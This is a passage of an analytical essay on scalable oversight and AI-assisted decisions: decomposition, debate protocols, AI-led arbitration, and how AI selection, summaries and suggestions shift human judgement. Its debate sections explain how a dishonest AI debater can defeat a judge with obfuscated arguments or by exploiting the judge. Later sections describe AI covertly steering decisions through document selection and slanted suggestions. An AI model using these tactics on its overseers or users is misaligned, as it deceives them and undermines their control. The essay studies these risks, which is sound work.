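The research organisation Ought studied decomposition without any AI. Its researchers wanted to know when a group of people could do complex thinking if each person saw only a small piece of the problem. They called this idea factored cognition.

In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim, true or false, using sub-claims and short quotations. Another expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A fixed rule combined their estimates and accepted the claim only if every step passed.

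Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose the most favourable passing mark after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 59% under another reasonable setting. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

Under that second setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world although China had banned the film. The sub-claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad about the politics. The reviewer was instead pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The mistake was in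 how the sub-claims were combined, which is hard to challenge with quotations about each one.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied decomposition to a language model. A fixed program cut a book into chunks, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, repeating this until one summary of the whole book remained. During training, people wrote sample summaries and compared the model's attempts, but they saw only the text the model had been given for that step. The researchers estimated that training on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement, because someone would have had to read the book.

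Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received the same scores, but on average the model did much worse than people. Its whole-book summaries also scored lower than its work on any single step because errors from the lower levels accumulated.

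Some errors came from splitting books into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes it clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. A reader who saw only that passage might have approved the summary. Wu and colleagues note a similar problem with detective stories, where a summary may drop an early detail that only becomes important in light of the ending.

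### Who chooses, who answers and who combines

Recent work has also reversed the usual arrangement by having AI set the questions and people answer the hard ones. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used a method they call subtask delegation. GPT-5-mini split a question into subtasks, answered each one and reported its confidence. People answered the subtasks where its confidence was below 0.8, and GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

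| Method | Chooses the sub-questions | Answers them | Combines the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH | Person | Copies of the person | Person |
| Iterated amplification | Person, then a model imitating the person | AI | Person, then a model imitating the person |
| Recursive reward modelling | Person judging the work | AI | Person judging the work |
| Film-review experiment | Expert who wrote the argument | Judges who see one step each | Fixed rule |
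| Book summaries | Fixed program | AI | AI |
| Subtask delegation | AI | People where AI is unsure, AI elsewhere | AI |

AI can therefore replace a person in choosing the sub-questions, answering them, or combining the answers. In the deadline case, an AI that chose the sub-questions might ask only which refusal the deadline ran from. The arbitrator could answer that question carefully and still dismiss the claim without considering whether the clause was valid. An AI that answered the sub-questions would settle steps 4 and 5 directly. Combining the answers is mechanical here, but it would be the hardest task if the outcome depended on weighing, say, the wording of a refusal against what was said at a later meeting.

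Counting the steps a person performed would miss these differences. Under subtask delegation, a person might answer every difficult part of a question but have no say in the conclusion drawn from the answers.

According to the survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a fixed list of sub-questions written by people makes a model's work more predictable and lets them build in checks for its known weaknesses. But a fixed list cannot adapt to the particular problem, which is a reason to involve a language model in writing it. For example, an arbitrator who always used the same list of questions about deadlines would miss whatever was unusual about the care home's agreement.

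Xu and colleagues tested subtask delegation on the 191 questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was lowest. People's accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, by 18 on very hard academic questions and by 10 on factual questions that call for a web search. Each gain was measured on a few dozen questions at most. Accuracy did not improve on three sets of questions about spotting deception. They suggest that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about, while people needed to notice whether the speaker was being deceptive. If so, the questions were broken into the wrong parts, and better answers to those parts would not have helped.

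### Forty steps with a 2% error rate

Long chains of reasoning also magnify small errors. Suppose that a question has three sub-questions, each of those has three more, and each of those has three more again. The tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 steps. Somebody answers the 27 at the bottom directly and the other 13 by combining three answers. If each step is right with probability 0.98, errors are independent and the final answer needs every step, then the chance that the whole is right is:

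*0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45*

A system that gets 98% of its steps right would therefore get the whole question wrong more often than not. Checking some of the steps helps less than one might expect:

| What the checker does | Chance that the whole is right |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% |
| Corrects any errors in 10 steps | 55% |
| Corrects any errors in 20 steps | 67% |
| Corrects any errors in all 27 bottom steps | 77% |
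| Corrects any errors in 38 steps | 96% |
| Reviews all 40 steps but catches only half of the errors | 67% |

A clean sample is not very reassuring either. If a checker looks at 10 steps and finds them all correct, the chance that the whole is right is still only 55%. Sampling works better for estimating an error rate across many pieces of work, as the auditing agent did when it rechecked 30 papers for Vaccaro and colleagues. Checking the existing steps also cannot make up for a missing one. If nobody asked whether the clause was valid, the award could be wrong even though every recorded answer was correct.

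Both assumptions matter a great deal. Copies of the same model probably make similar mistakes, so their errors may cluster in a few trees and leave the others free of errors. Without independence, a 2% error rate per step could leave anywhere from 20% to 98% of whole answers right. Clustering raises the average share of right answers, but it makes checking harder if the checker is another copy of the model and misses the same errors.

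The answer may also not depend on every step being right. If each combining step needs only two of its three inputs to be right, the same 40 steps give a correct final answer about 98% of the time. An argument with several independent supports can still reach the right conclusion when one of them is wrong. The deadline case works more like a chain, because a mistake about either the clause or the starting date can reverse the outcome.

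### Scoring steps and judging debates

Developers can try to lower the error rate of each step through process supervision, a form of training in which a person or a scoring model marks each step of an AI's reasoning. Ordinary training might mark only the final answer. According to the review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), most of the evidence for process supervision comes from mathematics and programming, where a single step can often be verified. In open-ended work, there is often no agreed way to mark a step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers having people check the easier parts of a research task and use those judgements to assess the whole, but finds it unclear whether this works for research whose quality is a matter of judgement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats as an open question which tasks can usefully be broken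 into parts.

Debate adds an opponent with a reason to look for errors. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a debate can narrow a question. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function, and the second disputes one call to a software library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use, which a person can look up without reading the program.

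In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman described the hope that every answer people rely on would be backed by a context in which the human "fully understood why that answer is correct". The software example falls short of that, because the judge understands one fact about a library and trusts the opposing AI to have raised any more serious problem. This may be good supervision, but the judge does very little of the reasoning.

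Debate seems to help people, at least modestly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in all. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read arguments produced by Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. After a debate between two copies of the model, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve.

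The increase is encouraging, but people who had read a debate were still wrong about 42% of the time on a question with two possible answers. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. Carro and colleagues report that, in other recent work, training models through debate has made them less likely to exploit flaws in how they are scored, but that debaters can also learn to exploit the judge.

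*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the judge and the supervised system, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that a liar can win a debate by being more convincing. It reports better results when AI systems work together to resolve their disagreement, though a fundamentally dishonest model could defeat that method too.

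### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate works only if the honest side can point the judge to the error. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe human debaters arguing about physics problems before human judges. The researchers blocked several tricks. For example, they stopped dishonest debaters from dodging questions by using a stricter format that made both sides commit to explicit claims. But they found no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which have many steps and only a few flawed ones. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can tell which steps are flawed.

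Their simplest illustration uses a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value *X* and none above it. One of those statements must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. If the debate moves to one range, the dishonest debater splits that range again. Whichever branch the judge follows, the debate will almost certainly end in a small range that contains no factor.

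The honest debater can offer a proof that the test works. But the dishonest debater can reply that the proof must contain an error that is too hard to find. The two positions look much alike to the judge, because in each, one side says that a long argument is probably sound and the other says that it probably isn't.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since factoring is clearly the harder problem. But as far as they could tell, equally confusing arguments could be built for every physics question they had been studying. The debater defends a wrong answer with a sub-claim that has about an even chance of being true, then defends that sub-claim with another, and so on. After enough rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

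They considered whether people could detect dishonest arguments by their mismatch with how the debater had come to believe the answer. But honest experts also present arguments that differ from their own reasoning. An expert may know the answer from long experience and then have to construct a step-by-step case for a layperson. So an argument is weak evidence of how anyone reached its conclusion, even if a reader can follow every step.

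Spot checks are no better against obfuscation. If one step in a million is wrong, a judge who examines 1,000 random steps will find the error about once in 1,000 attempts. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people should trust an argument only if random checking would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because the argument is small enough or because only many flaws could overturn it.

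### Estimating errors without finding them

The new protocol proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer requires the honest side to find the flaw. It has two AI debaters, a prover and an estimator:

1. The prover answers the question and splits it into sub-claims that support the answer.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
3. The prover picks one sub-claim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
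4. They split that sub-claim in the same way, and continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Each round compares the estimator's earlier figure with what its newer figures imply, and the last round compares it with the person's judgement.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten sub-claims, one of which is false, but cannot tell which one. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover cannot pick a sub-claim for which that estimate is reliably too high or too low, so it gains almost nothing from the deception. In the older form of debate, the honest side would have had to name the false sub-claim.

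Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover with a suitable argument can always win, however much computing power the estimator has. They also proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power than its opponent.

The result about honest provers depends on two assumptions. The AI must be able to answer every sub-question in its argument, an assumption called provability. The argument must also be stable, so that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole. More exactly, if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*, and the protocol works best when *ρ* is small.

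Their example is a claim that most studies support a drug. If two-thirds of the studies do, flaws would have to overturn a quarter of the supporting studies to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4. If the claim needed every one of 100 studies to be sound, *ρ* would be 100.

When an honest prover can find no stable argument, the protocol rejects the right answer along with the wrong ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safer mistake, but it could exclude a lot of useful reasoning. In the deadline case, an estimator might reasonably give a 70% chance that the clause is valid and a 70% chance that the clock started in August. If the two are independent, the case for dismissal has a 49% chance of being right. Splitting the questions further might not help, because informed lawyers disagree about them and the protocol treats the person's judgement on the smallest questions as correct.

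The theorem also limits how finely the prover can divide a question at once. The upper bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each round. That factor is 512 for three sub-claims and about a billion for ten. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects more generally that debate theory has neglected how to ensure that a model learns to give the right answers.

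The paper's history shows how hard it is to check a long argument. Its first version's definition of stability made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026, about a year after the original.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid much of this difficulty by writing a proof in a formal language and having a program check every step. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that AI had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in this way. The result means that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data by reading exponentially less of the data than an ordinary computer needs to read.

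PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and that the proof checker Lean accepted it. People chose the problem, and the system drew on the ideas of several human mathematicians, but AI did all three jobs involved in decomposing and solving it: working out the intermediate claims, proving them and putting them together.

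Here AI replaced human reasoning about as completely as it could, yet people can fully verify the result without following the argument, as long as they confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture and trust Lean. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026), who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, wrote that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because Lean had certified it and other experts had gone through it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition explaining why the conjecture is true.

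People can check a proof long before they understand it. Later that month, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic models had produced the proof in 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

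The 40-step calculation shows why it matters that Lean checks everything. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, the chance that all were sound would be about 1 in 36 million. No amount of sampling could make up for that. Lean has had bugs, some of which allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson wants developers to fix such problems urgently. But he notes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have been withdrawn.

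Arbitration has no proof checker like Lean, because no agreed set of rules determines whether a refusal in August was clear enough to start the time limit. Even if it had one, that would satisfy only someone who wanted the right answer, not a trainee's teacher or parties who wanted their chosen arbitrator to decide.

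## How selecting, summarising and answering first can shape a human decision

In all three versions of the 90-day deadline case, AI finds the relevant letters and puts them in order. Stefer and Fricke include such work on their green list, and the AI Act exempts it as preparatory, because it seems to leave the reasoning to the arbitrator. Some organising does, but an AI that chooses which letters the arbitrator reads, or how to describe them, can settle a question before the arbitrator has thought of it. An arbitrator who sees the AI's answer first may never form their own.

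### Organising without deciding

Organising is pure if it adds no premise and answers no open question. A premise is anything a later step could use as a reason, such as a label calling the August refusal an "initial response". A question is open if informed people could disagree about the answer and the answer could affect the outcome.

Sorting 20 letters by the date at the top, oldest first, meets this definition. If the rule also covers undated letters and letters with the same date, only one order is correct. Whoever sorts them has nothing to decide, and anyone can check the work by sorting the letters again.

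Choosing letters is different, as an invented example shows. Suppose that the file holds 20 documents and an AI picks five for the arbitrator to read. The number of possible selections is:

*20! ÷ (5! × 15!) = 15,504*

Information theory measures choices in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Picking one of 15,504 sets takes about 14 bits, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. Saying whether the notice came in time takes one bit. A selection can therefore easily convey the verdict, even if none of the selected documents states it. Sorting by a fixed rule takes no bits, because the rule leaves nothing to choose.

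If the two refusals are among the 20 documents and the clause is valid, the possible selections divide like this:

| The five documents include | Number of selections | How the notice of 10 January looks |
|---|---|---|
| The November refusal only | 3,060 | In time |
| The August refusal only | 3,060 | Late |
| Both refusals | 816 | Depends on the answer at step 4 |
| Neither refusal | 8,568 | Impossible to tell |

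In either of the first two rows, the arbitrator could reason flawlessly and still reach the answer that the selection had fixed.

The selection could convey at most 14 bits. An honest AI looking for the most relevant letters would normally include both refusals, and the arbitrator could open the other 15 documents. But relevance is an open question here. An AI that treated the August refusal as provisional would have a reason to leave it out, and doing so would answer step 4.

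Even a rule that leaves the AI no discretion, such as listing only the letters that contain the word "final", might exclude the August refusal. The arbitrator should therefore choose the rule before the AI applies it.

By this definition, step 2 is pure organising if the AI lists only dates and quotations. Step 1 usually involves more than organising, although the arbitration lists and the AI Act treat the two steps alike.

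### Suggestions that writers could ignore

An AI can be in a position to steer a decision without actually steering it. The best evidence that AI suggestions do steer people comes from experiments on writing.

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Instructions the writers couldn't see made the assistant argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Writers could accept a suggestion word by word, ask for another or ignore it.

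Writers whose assistant was slanted towards one view were about twice as likely to argue for that view as those writing alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of the people whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The average shift in attitude was small, at 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one.

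Haste explains only part of the result. The effect on what people wrote was about half a standard deviation overall, and a third of a standard deviation among people who spent four to six minutes on the task. Most writers also didn't copy blindly, since they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant's side, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

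A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), reports two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions in its favour from GPT-3.5, some read the same arguments as a list before writing, and others wrote alone. On a five-point scale, the attitudes of people who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's side than those of people who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect. Attitudes moved towards the AI's side even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions.

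The second experiment used GPT-4 and four topics, including the death penalty and fracking. Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the writing task and told others immediately after it. Neither step reduced the shift in attitudes. This is discouraging for any rule that relies on telling arbitrators to be careful. However, the researchers measured attitudes only shortly after the task, so the shift may fade.

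Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for the mechanism. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions, and analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness or addiction, had almost four times the odds of writing about it. When only the words they typed themselves were counted, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Some of this link may come from writers influencing the suggestions, because the assistant continued whatever they had already begun. But the experiment assigned the assistant's slant at random, and the favourable and critical assistants led people to write about noticeably different topics.

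Judging by the interviews, people seem to have felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, even though they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered. One writer had planned to concentrate on the benefits of social media, then accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Similarly, an arbitrator could find nothing wrong with five genuine letters, even though the selection happened to leave out the August refusal.

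These assistants had a deliberately strong slant, and the writers were giving opinions, with no duty to reach a fair decision. An arbitrator who has read both sides' arguments should be harder to influence. But an arbitrator may see much longer AI text than these writers did, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions more than shorter ones.

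### Summaries that claim too much

Summarising a text means choosing what to include and how to word it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested the wording. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from 10 language models and checked whether each one broadened the original conclusions. A summary could do this by dropping a qualification about who was studied, turning a past result into a present-tense fact, or turning a finding into a recommendation.

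In one trial, for example, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with diabetes. In its summary, Llama 3.3 described the drug as an "effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out that the trial's conclusion applied only to certain doses and a certain period.

Summaries from six of the 10 models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to state a broad conclusion. For 100 medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with summaries experts had written for a medical journal's readers. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they stated a broad conclusion. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries, which came from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, as in the experts' summaries.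 Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion in summaries of abstracts.

The problem was not universal, as summaries of abstracts by three Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Every model in the study is now old. Peters and Chin-Yee counted any broadening of a claim as an error, without checking whether the evidence justified it. They did not test whether the summaries changed anyone's decision.

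Still, small changes like these could matter a great deal in the deadline case. Suppose the authority had written in August that it could not approve payment on the documents it had then. Summarising this as "The authority refuses to pay" would drop the condition that makes November a plausible starting date. The arbitrator could catch this by reading the letter, but would have to go through the rest of the file to find a letter that the AI had left out.

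### Answering before or after the AI

Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that Mor Naaman, a co-author of all three writing studies, turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. The reason to write first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one meets and adjust too little when new evidence arrives. An arbitrator who reads the AI's answer first may anchor on it. Answering first does not remove the risk of anchoring, because the arbitrator may then anchor on their own answer and dismiss a good objection from the AI.

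*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Some saw the AI's estimates alongside the X-ray. Others had to record provisional answers before they saw the estimates, and could then revise their answers. The correct answers came from panels of 10 to 13 other radiologists.

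Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their provisional answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. They also found the AI less useful. Answering first made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings, perhaps because radiologists already take more care over these.

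The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its estimates immediately did only slightly better because they also followed its mistakes.

Fogliato and colleagues explain that earlier experiments with laypeople had mixed results. One found a marginal improvement in accuracy when people answered first, and another found no difference. A third, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), tested "cognitive forcing", which means designing an interface to make people think before they rely on advice. Such an interface might make them answer first, wait for the AI or ask for its help. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. But people liked these interfaces less, and most of the benefit went to those who enjoy demanding thought.

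No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two orders using a language model, so the evidence on current systems is indirect. In the second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, participants gave their opinions weeks before using the assistant and still moved towards its side. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, people also answered first, and reading a debate still made them more accurate. Answering first therefore doesn't prevent people from changing their minds, whether the change is helpful or harmful.

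*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports another experiment, which did not use a language model. Participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI with a known bias. They changed about 33% of their answers when the AI disagreed and almost none when it agreed.

### What prior commitment improves and what it costs

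Whether answering first makes decisions more accurate depends on who is usually right. Suppose that a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, so that exactly one of them is right. The AI is right in a share *q* of such disagreements, and the person switches to its answer in a share *s* of them, regardless of whether it is right. The person's final answer is then correct in this share of the disagreements:

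*s × q + (1 − s) × (1 − q)*

If answering first lowers *s*, the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer, from 50% to 30%, the effect on accuracy in those disagreements depends on *q*, the share in which the AI is right. The person's accuracy falls from 50% to 42% when *q* is 70%, but rises from 50% to 58% when *q* is 30%. People who can tell good advice from bad would do better than this in both cases, but the radiologists who answered first became less likely to follow advice whether it was good or bad.

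Someone who wants only accurate decisions should therefore be wary of having the person commit to an answer before seeing the AI's when the AI is clearly better than the person. Parties who want their chosen arbitrator to decide still have a reason to prefer this order, because it ensures that the arbitrator has formed a view.

It also leaves a record, so if the arbitrator first writes that the clock started in November and later rules that it started in August, a reader can ask what changed. Such a record would have helped show which of two possible histories lay behind the Quebec award with the invented authorities.

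It is uncertain how much time answering first adds. It did not slow the radiologists down, but everyone in that experiment had to assess all 33 findings anyway. If an arbitrator hoped to save time by having AI do steps 4 and 5, answering first would remove most of that saving.

Committing to an answer first also protects the arbitrator only from influence that comes afterwards. If the arbitrator commits after reading five letters that an AI selected, or a chronology in which the AI described the August refusal as an "initial response", the AI has already influenced the answer. The arbitrator would have to read the parties' own submissions and at least skim the file before seeing any AI summary to form a fully independent first view. That may be impossible in a case with thousands of documents. A more modest rule would let AI search and sort from the start, but withhold its descriptions and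 conclusions until the arbitrator has committed to an answer.

### How the AI arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator puts the AI's answer first. The procedure below combines the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) with the fuller account on its website, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*:

1. The claimant files a case online and pays $2,500. The other party has 10 business days to agree to the procedure. If it refuses, the case can go to ordinary arbitration.
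2. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
3. The AI summarises each party's material, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then produces a timeline, a summary of the whole case and a list of key issues, and the parties comment on these for the human arbitrator.
4. The AI summarises the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit them.
5. The AI analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
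6. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, then signs the final award.

The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. The award is due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments.

Parties who choose the American Arbitration Association's AI-led arbitration consent to having the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalises. The 2025 version of the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* did not include the words "revising as needed" in that clause, although arbitrators could already rewrite the draft. The association tells prospective users that only the human arbitrator decides the case. Elsewhere, it describes the future of arbitration as "AI-led and human-guided".

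These descriptions are compatible if deciding means having the final word. But the arbitrator receives the AI's analysis of the issues and then its draft award, and the rules don't require the arbitrator to record a view before seeing either. The procedure therefore resembles the workflow in which radiologists saw the AI's estimates from the start. The association could change this fairly easily by having the arbitrator write a short provisional answer to each key issue after editing the issues at step 4, and having the platform withhold the AI's analysis until then.

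### Safeguards and savings

The procedure has several safeguards besides the parties' consent. The parties know who their arbitrator is, and the arbitrator must disclose possible conflicts of interest. The American Arbitration Association will replace an arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the draft cites the record, arbitrators receive training in reviewing the AI's analyses, and the arbitrator is responsible for correcting the AI's errors. A committee within the association oversees the system.

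The parties' review at step 3 may be the most valuable protection against slanted selection. Mayer Brown says that parties often feel a judge or arbitrator has misunderstood their evidence or arguments, and this review lets them check. In the deadline case, the authority would object if the timeline left out its August refusal, and the care home would object if the timeline called that refusal final. Unlike the people in the writing experiments, both sides know what the timeline should include and have a strong reason to look for it.

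That protection doesn't cover the AI's analyses of the key issues or its draft award, because the parties don't see them. If the AI started the clock in August for a bad reason, only the arbitrator could notice before signing. Keeping drafts private is normal in arbitration, and it stops the parties from arguing the case again. But it also means nobody with an interest in finding an error checks steps 4 and 5.

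The association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less, though in one place it puts the savings at 35–45%. In October 2025, before the launch, it attributed similar figures to early testing. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* reports a more ambitious projection that a small case would take 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75, a reduction of 40–50%. If the parties used all the time that the current rules allow for the response and three rounds of submissions, those stages alone would take 40 business days, or about eight weeks. The projected times are therefore possible only if the parties file early or the days are counted from a later date.

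Lower costs could matter a lot to a small builder with a modest claim, who might otherwise get no hearing. But the published savings don't show whether awards are as good as before, or how often arbitrators reverse the AI's preliminary decision. These questions will matter more if the system spreads, and the law firm Dechert reported in 2026 that the association planned to extend it to other kinds of dispute that year.

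### Human assistants also select and frame

A defender of AI assistance can reply that clerks and junior lawyers also choose which documents a busy arbitrator reads. The calculation with 20 documents would be the same if a clerk picked the five, so it is no reason to treat AI more strictly than a clerk.

The reply doesn't show that the arbitrator still does the reasoning when someone else selects the material. If a clerk left out the August refusal because it seemed provisional, the clerk would have answered step 4 for the arbitrator. Long practice may show that parties accept this risk when a person does the selecting, but it doesn't show that there is no risk.

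The reply also fails if the AI does the job worse than a human would. In one comparison, experts who summarised medical articles stayed closer to the originals than three AI systems did. The reply might succeed with a more faithful model, or against a less careful human. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that scientists and science reporters often overgeneralise too, and that press offices may have stronger reasons to exaggerate than the experts in their study.

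An AI system can also affect more cases than a clerk can. If a clerk habitually describes early refusals as provisional, this affects one arbitrator's cases, whereas the same habit in an AI system could affect every case on a platform. Arbitrators who compared notes would then find that their summaries agreed. A shared system is easier to test and correct, but only if somebody looks for the problem.

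The reply is strongest when someone with the opposite interest can challenge the selection. Lawyers select and frame information far more aggressively than clerks do, but arbitrators cope because they know whom each lawyer represents and hear from the other side. The writers in the 2023 experiment had one assistant and nobody to argue against it, and most of them thought it was balanced.

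## How handing over steps affects skill and understanding

An arbitrator who relies on a clerk or an AI to pick out the important letters gets less practice at reading whole files. Over several years, this could make the arbitrator worse at spotting what matters, even if every selection was fair. Researchers have begun to measure such effects, usually by having people work with AI and then testing them without it. The results depend partly on which steps the AI took over, what people were trying to achieve, and how they used the AI's answers.

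### Why people offload and what it costs them

People usually offload a task when they expect using an aid to be easier or more reliable than doing the task in their heads. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert explain this choice through metacognition, a person's judgement of their own thinking. These judgements can be wrong. Someone who underrates their memory may write down a number they would have remembered, while someone who overrates it may miss an appointment because they didn't set a reminder.

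People usually perform better while they have an aid, because they can hold only a few things in mind at once. An arbitrator who notes down the two refusal dates can concentrate on what the letters say. The drawback appears when the aid is gone. People tend to remember what they have attended to and get better at what they have practised, so the arbitrator may not recall the dates a week later. That matters little, but losing the ability to tell a firm refusal from a provisional one would be more serious.

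Offloading may also become a habit. Storm, Stone and Benjamin found that people rely more on the internet as a memory aid after each use, according to the Medical Xpress news report *Cognitive Offloading*. For generative AI, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a "cognitive debt cycle" proposed by researchers who had surveyed 299 science and engineering students. In this cycle, students who repeatedly delegate become less able to work alone and so delegate more. It is hard to tell from a survey whether delegating makes students less able to work alone or whether less able students delegate more.

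### Effort that builds the skill

Some effort teaches a person nothing. Cognitive load theory, from the psychology of learning, separates the effort of understanding the material from effort the task adds for other reasons, such as a badly laid-out worksheet. A law student learns little from retyping a notice clause but much more from working out what it means. If AI does the retyping, the student has more time to work out the meaning.

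This suggests a structural test. A teacher or employer names the skill a person should learn or keep, marks the steps that exercise it, and leaves those steps to the person. For a trainee arbitrator in the 90-day deadline case, these would be steps 4 and 5 and probably step 3; for a trainee paralegal, steps 1 and 2. Another person can then compare the marked steps with a record of who did them.

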